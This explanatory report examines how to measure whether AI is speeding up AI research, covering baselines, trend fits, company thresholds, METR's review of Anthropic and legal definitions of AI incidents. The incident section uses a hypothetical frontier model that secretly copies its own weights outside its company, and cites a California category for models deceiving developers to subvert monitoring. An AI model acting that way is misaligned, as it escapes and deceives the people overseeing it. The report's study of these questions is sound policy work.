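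A fixed baseline makes most sense when the capacity to respond is also fixed. If a company's evaluation team can prepare safeguards for 10 points of progress a year, a 40-point year overwhelms it, however fast the previous year was. With a moving baseline, that year would look normal if the previous one had been just as fast. A moving baseline is also risky when the company that must act decides when to update it, because the company could redefine fast progress as normal just before reaching the limit.

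However, a fixed baseline eventually stops distinguishing one year from another. If progress stays at 40 points a year, the ratio to year 1 remains 8, which is above the company's limit, so the alarm stays on and can't signal a further rise to 60 points. A moving baseline detects such changes and suits a company that has expanded its evaluation team to match the new pace, but it overreacts to single unusual years if the window is short. After gains of 5, 25 and 5 points, a one-year baseline gives ratios of 5 and then 0.2, so a return to the normal pace looks like a collapse.

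Oceanographers have had the same argument about marine heatwaves. Hobday, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *A hierarchical approach to defining marine heatwaves*, defined one as at least five days warmer than the 90th percentile for that place and time of year over a 30-year historical period. As the oceans warm, temperatures exceed a fixed threshold more often. Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023), in *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, cite a report that put the Gulf of Maine in a heatwave for more than 80% of 2021, and warn of a future "perpetual heatwave". They would use the term only for extremes measured against a shifting baseline, and call the combination of long-term warming and short extremes "total heat exposure". The reply *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up* (2023) objects that a shifting baseline could make the danger seem almost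 unchanged while the damage to marine life increases. Both sides have a point, because corals bleach at particular temperatures, whereas a fishing fleet needs to know whether warm water will soon pass or will last. *Baseline matters*, by Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues including both Hobday and Amaya, suggests that decision-makers could receive results from several baselines.

The same solution would work for AI progress. An evaluator could report total progress since a fixed year and the departure from the recent trend as two separately named measures. A capability threshold should be based on total progress, because an ability to attack hospitals is just as dangerous when it was expected. The departure from the recent trend is more useful for deciding whether the company's forecasts and test intervals still work.

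### Exponential growth or an S-curve

METR's doubling times all assume exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), argues that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well:

horizon = ceiling × σ(a × date + b)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the previous section. The curve rises almost exponentially at first, reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling, and then levels off. Ge and colleagues fitted it to 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. They claim only that a plateau is plausible enough to take seriously, not that they have proved progress will level off.

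METR rejects this form because it sees no evidence of a slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve says very little about the ceiling. Well below the ceiling, the formula is approximately:

horizon ≈ ceiling × e^(a × date + b)

Doubling the ceiling and reducing b by 0.69 leaves these early values unchanged but delays the inflection point by one doubling time. With a seven-month doubling time, a ceiling 16 times as high would delay it by 28 months without changing the early curve. Distinguishing the two ceilings requires results from models near the inflection point.

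Ge and colleagues believe the bend was already visible. Their S-curve has an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the S-curve to errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to errors in logarithms, so the comparison favours the S-curve. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models dominate the total. Missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds 4 to the total squared error, while missing a 180-minute horizon by a ninth adds 400. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves on the same data used to fit them.

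Later results contradict the simple S-curve unless nearly every uncertainty is resolved in its favor. On the older tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. If the inflection point lay between them, the ceiling was roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was estimated at 289 minutes on those tasks, although its interval began at 110. Opus 4.6 then reached 719 minutes on the newer tasks. Even if the ceiling rises by the 55% that GPT-5 gained from the change of tasks, it is only about 310 minutes, less than half of the Opus 4.6 value. METR's most severe combination of adjustments, which uses only private tasks and corrects for noisy task lengths, lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate to about that level.

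The paper's second model is harder to test. It divides ability into the skill of the base model and the gain from reasoning:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

Both parts follow S-curves, with inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. When Ge and colleagues multiplied the parts, growth in the second took over as the first slowed, so the total kept growing quickly. They prove that, in a simplified version, several such curves at regular intervals can look exponential until the last one levels off. A long exponential record may then be a succession of separate breakthroughs, which continues only if another arrives in time, and we cannot determine that from past data.

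This second model gives almost the same forecast as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then levels off, so the high values for Opus 4.6 are not evidence against the predicted plateau. By early September, METR had added no model to its tracker since 8 May, and its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours anyway. The time-horizon data therefore ended shortly before the two forecasts separated. On TasteVal, the test of AI research described earlier, the newest models still showed rapid growth in the compute multiplier. This is evidence against a general plateau by September, but it does not directly test a forecast about time horizons.

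Whether a result counts as a jump can depend on the form of the trend. If an evaluator uses the plateau as the baseline, a model that continues the old exponential will count as a large jump. The hyperbola fitted to warships had the opposite effect and almost eliminated the SS Great Eastern's jump. The exponential is the safer assumption for planning a company's safeguards, because a company that wrongly assumes a plateau will be unprepared for ordinary progress, while one that wrongly assumes exponential growth will have prepared too early.

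### Which models belong in the baseline

METR's tracker covers public models, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable ones. At one point the tracker had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A missing model makes the next step in the series look larger. This matters little if the analyst compares each model with a trend over time, but it can mislead anyone who compares it only with the previous one in the series.

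Release dates also distort the apparent rate of progress. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, each 4 points better than the last, and normally releases it at once. If it holds one model back for two months and releases the next on time, the public record shows a gain of 4 points after five months and another 4 points after one month. Progress seems to slow and then speed up to three times its normal pace, although the company's models improved at a constant rate.

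Internal completion dates avoid this problem and give earlier warning. They are especially important for automated AI research, because a company can use a model to speed up its own work before anyone outside has access. But outsiders usually lack these dates, and companies may disagree about when a model is finished. Outside analysts can still use public release dates if their conclusions are about public access, not the pace of development.

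A company that is catching up can jump above its own trend without advancing the industry's frontier. Suppose the best model in the industry scores 160. A smaller company's models have been gaining 4 points per quarter, and its latest scored 140, so its trend predicts 144 a quarter later. Its next model, released that quarter, scores 156, which is 12 points above the trend but still below the industry's best. The world has gained no new ability, but the company may have safeguards suited to a model at 144, so its own trend is the right baseline for its internal decisions. Regulators who want to know whether new dangers have appeared need the industry's trend as well.

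Excluding models also changes the usual scatter. In the series at the start of this section, the models at months 6 and 24 are above the line. If they came from another company and the analyst left them out, the remaining four would lie exactly on a straight line. The scatter would then be zero, so any departure from the line would look infinitely unusual. Real series are never that tidy, but leaving out models that are far from the trend always risks making the next model seem more exceptional than it is.

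### Choosing breakpoints after the results

METR has published six doubling times for its old and new task sets, using three starting dates for each. At these rates, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 4.1 over 180 days. A model that triples the previous horizon in that time is ahead of four of these trends and behind the other two. An analyst who chooses a trend after seeing the model can therefore call it a jump or a disappointment, and cite a METR figure either way.

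Allowing a breakpoint in the trend gives the analyst even more freedom. If the trend in the invented series can change slope at the last old model, the new line passes through the 512-minute model, and that model's residual falls to zero. The analyst would then read the same result as a faster trend with no jump, rather than as an uncertain jump.

The test used for TasteVal corrects for a search over dates, but it cannot correct for choices that an analyst makes informally and never reports. As with capability thresholds, the best protection is to publish the scale, trend form, starting date, models and breakpoint rule before testing the new model. If it is too late for that, the analyst can report every reasonable baseline, as METR did with its starting dates, or apply each rule to earlier models and see which one best predicted their successors. The choice of baseline hardly matters when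 a model is above all the plausible trends by more than the measurement error, but it determines whether Opus 4.6 counts as a jump.

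## Company thresholds for faster progress, and whether they have been crossed

A company that writes down a threshold commits in advance to a baseline and a size of speedup, so analysts have less freedom to choose a convenient baseline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI speeding up AI research. Their baselines and sizes differ, so a pace of progress that requires stronger safeguards at one company may require no action at another.

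### The three thresholds

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions of the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

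Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research agent, or if it causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace has to last several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks, implying about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

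Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold when people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating" from historical rates as a result. The framework does not give a number for how large the acceleration must be.

| Company | Required pace | Baseline | Required cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Plausibly AI automating research |
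| OpenAI (Critical) | 5 times, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The model |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Use of the model in AI development |

Suppose a company's index rose by 15 points a year in 2024, and that this was also its fastest sustained rate before AI helped. Anthropic's threshold would then be 30 points a year and OpenAI's would be 75. A rate of 45 points a year would be well above Anthropic's threshold and well below OpenAI's, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it crossed Google DeepMind's.

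The earlier, 2025 version of Anthropic's policy compared progress with the average from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective compute. Both that baseline and the newer one are fixed, so they don't rise as progress speeds up, but the newer one is harder to exceed if the pace had already risen for other reasons. That seems to have happened. Ho and colleagues' analysis puts progress at very roughly 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 16 after it, so the ordinary pace of 2025 already looks like a doubling compared with the slower period.

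### Faster staff and faster progress

Evaluators can use test scores to estimate the rate of progress in Anthropic's first condition, but they cannot use them to establish the cause that the second condition specifies. A company might progress twice as fast with no help from AI because it had greatly increased its computing power. Progress might also fail to accelerate at a company whose AI did half the research, if good ideas were becoming harder to find.

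Staff productivity looks like the obvious evidence for the cause, but a given gain in productivity produces a much smaller gain in progress. Cotra works through the difference, starting from effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, its two factors add up:

overall progress = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

If algorithms supply half of overall progress and AI affects only the algorithms, algorithmic progress must triple for overall progress to double. If algorithms supply two thirds, algorithmic progress must increase by a factor of 2.5.

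Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes, as a simplification, that labour and experiments are equally important:

algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling algorithmic progress with the same computing power for experiments takes nine times the labour. She puts the requirement at four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. She guesses that the necessary speed-up is around ten after several months of fast progress.

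By the same formulas, if staff became four times as productive, algorithmic progress would double and overall progress would rise by only 50%. A company could therefore report a fourfold productivity gain and truthfully say that it was below a threshold of doubled overall progress.

Anthropic reported a gain of about that size with Mythos Preview. Under a strict reading given in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the claim means that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour without it. The speed-up would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. The paper calls a gain of that kind very unlikely.

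Later self-reports were higher still, averaging about 12 times for staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra notes that the average is surprisingly close to her estimate of ten, but self-reports are weak support for it because people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI. Anthropic also reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in *When AI builds itself*, but conceded that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain.

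### A common floor of five times the baseline

Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for automated research on the observed rate of progress, whatever its cause. They argue that automated research could worsen many risks at once, while cyber and biological misuse follow identifiable routes to harm. A company reaches their shared minimum threshold if it progresses at five times the baseline rate or more for at least three months. Companies could keep stricter thresholds, such as Anthropic's factor of two. A shared minimum would make it harder for a company with a weak or unverifiable threshold to pressure its competitors to match it.

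Their worked example is Mythos Preview. The index score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, and the baseline is 16.4 points a year:

yearly rate = (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.6 points

ratio to baseline = 43.6 ÷ 16.4 = 2.66

The model was far below the floor, although its pace was more than double the baseline. But the result depends heavily on the denominator:

| Baseline (points a year) | Ratio | At least 5 times? |
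|---|---|---|
| 16.4 | 2.66 | No |
| 13.6 | 3.2 | No |
| 10 | 4.4 | No |
| 8.7 | 5.0 | Borderline |
| 8 | 5.4 | Yes |

The last row is roughly the pace before April 2024, so an auditor who used those years as the baseline would reach the opposite conclusion about the same model. Measurement error could hardly reverse the conclusion, because with a baseline of 16.4, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the floor, 14 points above its actual score.

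The window is also a weak point because three months is only long enough to include one or two new models, so a single large step can look like a sustained rate. If progress returned to 16.4 points a year straight after Mythos Preview, the ratio would fall from 2.66 to 2.0 after another 88 days, and to 1.6 when measured over a full year. The floor's three-month minimum therefore excludes very brief bursts, but it doesn't establish that progress has accelerated permanently.

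Progress to the same model appears faster when measured over a shorter period. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and converts the difference in their index scores into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. At METR's doubling time since 2024, that many doublings would take a little over eight months, so progress was about four times as fast as usual. Two months is too short a period to count towards the floor. The analysis also estimates Mythos Preview's time horizon at 87 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

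### Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own scale

Anthropic's slope ratios for Mythos Preview range from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the choice of breakpoint. That choice could therefore decide whether a threshold of two was crossed, but it made no difference for the common floor, since the whole range is below five.

The company's residuals are easier to interpret. On a trend of 13.6 points a year, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above its predicted score, and Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was 1.0 point above its own.

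At that rate, Mythos Preview was about five months early (5.8 ÷ 13.6 × 12) and Opus 4.7 less than one month early. A series of public releases can therefore contain a large step followed within weeks by a model close to the trend. Opus 4.7's small residual doesn't show that Anthropic's progress had returned to normal, because the model was weaker than Mythos Preview and did not move the company's frontier.

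The residual also suggests a smaller jump than the gain that Anterola and colleagues used. At 13.6 points a year, the trend predicts about 5 points of progress in 134 days, so a gain of 16 points is 11 more than expected. Differences between scales may account for some of the gap between 11 and 5.8. Comparing two models also counts catching up as extra progress if the earlier model was below trend, which a residual does not.

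Scores on Anthropic's scale are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. Anthropic fits the same kind of statistical model to its own collection of results, which includes AI models that outsiders have never tested. Using a different set of benchmarks changes the estimates of benchmark difficulty, and therefore the score each AI model receives. Slope ratios can also differ if one collection has more of the tasks on which Claude models have improved fastest, such as coding.

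Anthropic decided in April that Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold, because it attributed the gains it could identify to human research and not to AI assistance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also raises the possibility that extra computing power had produced a temporary surge. Under Anthropic's rule, either explanation would mean the threshold had not been crossed, however fast the progress. The common floor would count the same acceleration regardless of its cause.

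### A verdict just below two

METR had already criticised how Anthropic reached such verdicts. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. Anthropic's staff survey was small, its questions were coarse and the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if the report had been its only evidence, but it was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

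In its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident that the speedup was below twofold, because its most concrete tests were saturating and no longer registered gains.

The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

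On a baseline of 15 points a year, factors of 1.97 and 2 differ by less than half a point a year, which no capability index can measure. "Not yet by a factor of 2" defensibly described the best estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it whether that estimate was 1.97 or 1.2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's broader judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

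METR published its full assessment of the August document in November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold should come before the danger, so crossing it means that safeguards are due even if a catastrophe is still unlikely.

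Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 between the Risk Report and METR's review. In the model's September 2026 system card, the company found no sustained doubling of progress caused by AI. It reported this finding for the release of one model, but the threshold concerns the pace of the whole company, which was already training stronger models.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on the most detailed outside inspection so far of how fast a leading AI company is progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR employees worked inside the company between 12 August and 29 October, putting in the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training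 compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but paid it nothing.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or another model can grade.

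Test scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI are the main public evidence. After October 2025, they rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is a better guide than the 95% interval to how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, and its low end would mean almost no acceleration.

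Unreleased models are an important part of the evidence. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Scores kept rising quickly in these models after the step at Mythos Preview. This makes it much harder to argue that progress took a single step and then returned to its old pace, as an analyst could still argue from public models alone. The internal models also raised Anthropic's slope ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a system card published shortly before.

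However, when METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Only the first explanation would weaken the case that Anthropic had reached a factor of two, so 1.4 can't simply replace 1.9 as the correct ratio.

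The restriction to well-specified tasks is more serious. METR acknowledges that it could be overstating the acceleration if "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade, have not sped up as much (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). Anthropic's threshold is about overall capabilities. If well-specified tasks made up half of what matters and had sped up by a factor of 2, while the rest had sped up by a factor of 1.2, the overall speedup would be 1.6.

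### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power, but that growth had not sped up. 80,000 Hours adds that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October, perhaps about 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

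Whether 80% is enough depends on which comparison the threshold calls for. If the old pace was 100 points and the new one is 190, AI would account for 72 of the extra 90 points, or 80% of the increase, and other causes for the remaining 18.

| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace with the old pace | 190 ÷ 100 | 1.9 |
| Old pace plus AI's share with the old pace | 172 ÷ 100 | 1.7 |
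| Present pace with the present pace without AI | 190 ÷ 118 | 1.6 |

The first comparison is closest to the threshold as Cotra describes it, which requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the faster pace. The third is closest to Anthropic's August description of its research, which compared the work with what would happen without AI. METR and Anthropic could agree on every number here and still disagree about whether AI had doubled the pace.

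The third comparison is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which cannot be measured from its actual progress. Good ideas may now be harder to find than they were in 2024, in which case the pace without AI would be below 118. If it had dropped to 95, the ratio would be exactly two.

The evidence on cause is also the hardest for the public to examine. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose where they depended on material it could not publish. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that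 researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Outsiders can therefore assess the rate better than the cause. For the rate, they have the ratio for test scores, its interval and how much it changes under other choices, though not all the underlying data. For the 80%, they have mainly METR's judgement. METR's independence and access make that judgement worth considerably more than the company's claim alone, but a second group could not repeat the analysis.

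In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for redacting methods, but it is less persuasive for results that could be published without explaining how Anthropic achieved them. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material consists of such results.

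### The dispute over the threshold

By early November the possible answers were close together, but they had different consequences:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic: not crossed |
| August | Models of 15 July | Anthropic: not yet twice as fast |
| September | Opus 5.5 | Anthropic: no sustained doubling caused by AI |
| November | Models of 15 July | METR: plausibly crossed |
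| November | Progress up to October | Anthropic: "may imminently meet" the threshold; Cotra: already crossed |

Anthropic's November statement appeared in the filing for its stock-market listing. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the inspection or see the unredacted report, reads the evidence differently. Cotra argues that progress is about twice as fast and that METR thinks AI is the main reason, which is all the policy requires.

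McCandlish did not say whether he agreed. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised a report in the following weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as the company's responsible scaling officer. The holder of that post made the judgement on Mythos Preview.

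Cotra's reading is more natural if METR's central estimate is right, but an estimate centred on the threshold doesn't show whether the true value is above it. If we treat the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability range around 1.9, the chance that the true ratio exceeds two is about 40%. For METR's broader judgement of "around twice", the chance is about even.

The baseline is also open to dispute. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose progress averaged 15 points a year over METR's period and is now 28.5, or 1.9 times as fast. If Anthropic had sustained 18 points a year during part of that period without much help from AI, the ratio would be 1.6. If AI had already helped in 2025 and the rate before that was 13, the ratio would be 2.2. Naming the dates or stating the rate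 in the policy would remove this dispute.

The words "observe or expect" favour Cotra's side, because Anthropic does not have to wait for a full year at double the pace if it already expects one. Strictly, "may imminently meet" is weaker than an expectation, but it is hard to see what a company should do differently in the weeks between the two. If its safeguards take months to build, waiting until a doubling is certain defeats the purpose of an early warning. Acting on a 40% chance means doing some work too early, but waiting could leave stronger models inside the company with weaker protection.

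It is still unclear whether the faster pace will last. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress within a year, but it changed its mind about them several times during the inspection and was not confident. In Cotra's model, progress can hold its present pace only if AI's contribution keeps growing. If later models add little to what researchers can do, progress should slow, and by late 2027 the past year would look like a long burst.

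### The same year on other measures

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would be far below the other numerical thresholds. A generation of models that took twenty weeks in 2024 would take between ten and eleven, compared with four in OpenAI's example. Reaching the common floor would require progress more than two and a half times as fast as the 1.9 pace. Google DeepMind's wording could cover a near-doubling, but the company has not said so, and METR's result applies only to Anthropic's progress.

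Other measures of recent progress give very different ratios:

| Measure | New pace ÷ old pace | At least 2 times? | At least 5 times? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index, all developers | 1.4 | No | No |
| Capabilities index, Anthropic | 1.9 | Just below | No |
| TasteVal compute multiplier | 4.7 | Yes | Just below |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | 7.1 | Yes | Yes |

The TasteVal ratio, calculated from doubling times of 14.0 and 3.0 months, could easily be above or below five, and the perplexity ratio depends on an unusually slow earlier period. Neither ratio establishes that any company has crossed its own threshold. But an auditor who applied the five-times floor to perplexity would find that OpenAI had exceeded it, while one who used an industry-wide capabilities index would find little more than a quarter of the required pace. A common floor must therefore also specify the measure if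 companies are to follow the same rule.

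## What counts as an incident, and when it is serious

Incident definitions apply to events, whereas thresholds for faster progress concern what models may soon be able to do. Companies, regulators and public databases use incident definitions to decide what to report, investigate or count. The definitions differ mainly in whether harm must already have happened and how severe it must be.

A hypothetical case makes the definitions easier to compare. A frontier model in use inside the company that built it copies its own weights to an outside server without permission. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Engineers discover the copy three days later. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used it or been harmed.

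### The OECD's five terms

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out terms that the OECD proposes for use across borders. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which one or more AI systems lead to harm, directly or indirectly, through their development, their use or a malfunction. The harm can be to health, property, communities or the environment. It can also be a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

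| Severity | Harm has occurred | Harm could plausibly occur |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the listed harms | Incident | Hazard |
| A death or other serious harm | Serious incident | Serious hazard |
| A society may be unable to cope | Disaster | Serious hazard |

Every disaster is a serious incident, and every serious incident is an incident. An event is a disaster if it disrupts a community and may exceed that community's capacity to cope, so the classification depends partly on where the event happens. An AI failure that closes one of a city's 20 hospitals might be a serious incident, while the same failure at a remote town's only hospital might be a disaster.

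The OECD defines harm broadly, counting psychological harm as harm to health and an organisation's financial and reputational losses as harm to property. But it leaves each jurisdiction to decide how severe harm must be to count as "serious", and it gives no probability for "plausibly". Perset and Aranda count AI models themselves as hazards, along with elements of a system's design, training and operating context.

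### "Serious incident" in EU law

The EU AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident" itself. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition in Article 3(49), which covers an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes.

| Limb | Outcome | Must harm have occurred? | Reporting deadline |
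|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health | Yes | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| (b) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| (c) | Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights | The infringement must have occurred, but nobody needs to have suffered injury or loss | 15 days |
| (d) | Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | 15 days |

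Read literally, limb (b) is narrow. If engineers fully restored power after a two-day regional blackout, a company could argue that the disruption, though serious, was not irreversible. Limb (c) is much wider because it lacks the word "serious", which the OECD's version includes. A recruitment system that unlawfully disadvantaged a single applicant could qualify.

These deadlines come from Article 73, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those in critical infrastructure. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the provider, usually the system's developer, must notify the national market surveillance authority. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules.

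The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to interpret these terms. Another law firm, Hunton, lists the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction, which include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Such an event is serious only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. The consultation closed in November 2025, but at the end of May 2026 the Commission's page still had only the draft.

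Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", have a separate duty to report serious incidents, mainly to the EU's AI Office. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the practical detail. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the deadlines for these models match those in the table, with an additional five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights (copying them out of the company). This category does not mention injury or loss. However, Article 3(49) does not list security breaches, so a company could argue that a breach is reportable only if it leads to one of the article's four outcomes.

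### "Critical safety incident" in California

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a narrower purpose. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its four categories of critical safety incident:

| Category | Event | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
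| 2 | Harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| 3 | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| 4 | A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No |

The first and third categories require at least a bodily injury, however minor. The theft of a model would qualify if the thieves used it in a way that broke one person's finger, but not if they gave it to a hostile government and nobody was hurt.

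The fourth category also requires that the deception happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and that it demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deceiving the developer during an ordinary coding test could therefore qualify, but telling a harmless lie would not.

Frontier developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public may also submit reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, though an earlier version required harm on a very large scale.

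### What the databases and researchers count

Public incident databases can use broader definitions because they impose no legal duties. The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The AIAAIC Repository requires a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm".

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the path to harm into stages. A hazard is a condition of the system, such as a security flaw. A situation arises when a system in that condition comes into contact with the outside world. The situation may lead to a near miss or a harm event, both of which they call incidents.

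### The leaked weights under each definition

| Definition | Does the leak qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Arguably | The company's own loss may be harm to property |
| OECD serious incident | Arguably | That loss would have to be serious |
| OECD disaster | No | No community has been disrupted |
| OECD hazard | Yes | Misuse could plausibly follow |
| OECD serious hazard | Depends on the model | It must be able to contribute to serious harm |
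| EU serious incident, Article 3(49) | Arguably | Only as serious harm to property |
| EU deadlines for general-purpose models | Yes, within 5 days | The list includes exfiltration of weights |
| California, categories 1 and 3 | No | Nobody has been injured |
| California, category 2 | Almost certainly not | No catastrophic harm is known |
| California, category 4 | Depends on the model's behaviour | It must have deceived the company and shown a materially higher risk |
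| AI Incident Database | Yes, if someone submits it | It is a near-harm event |
| AIAAIC Repository | Only once public | The definition requires publicity |
| Wei and Heim's incident | Probably | It is closest to a near miss |

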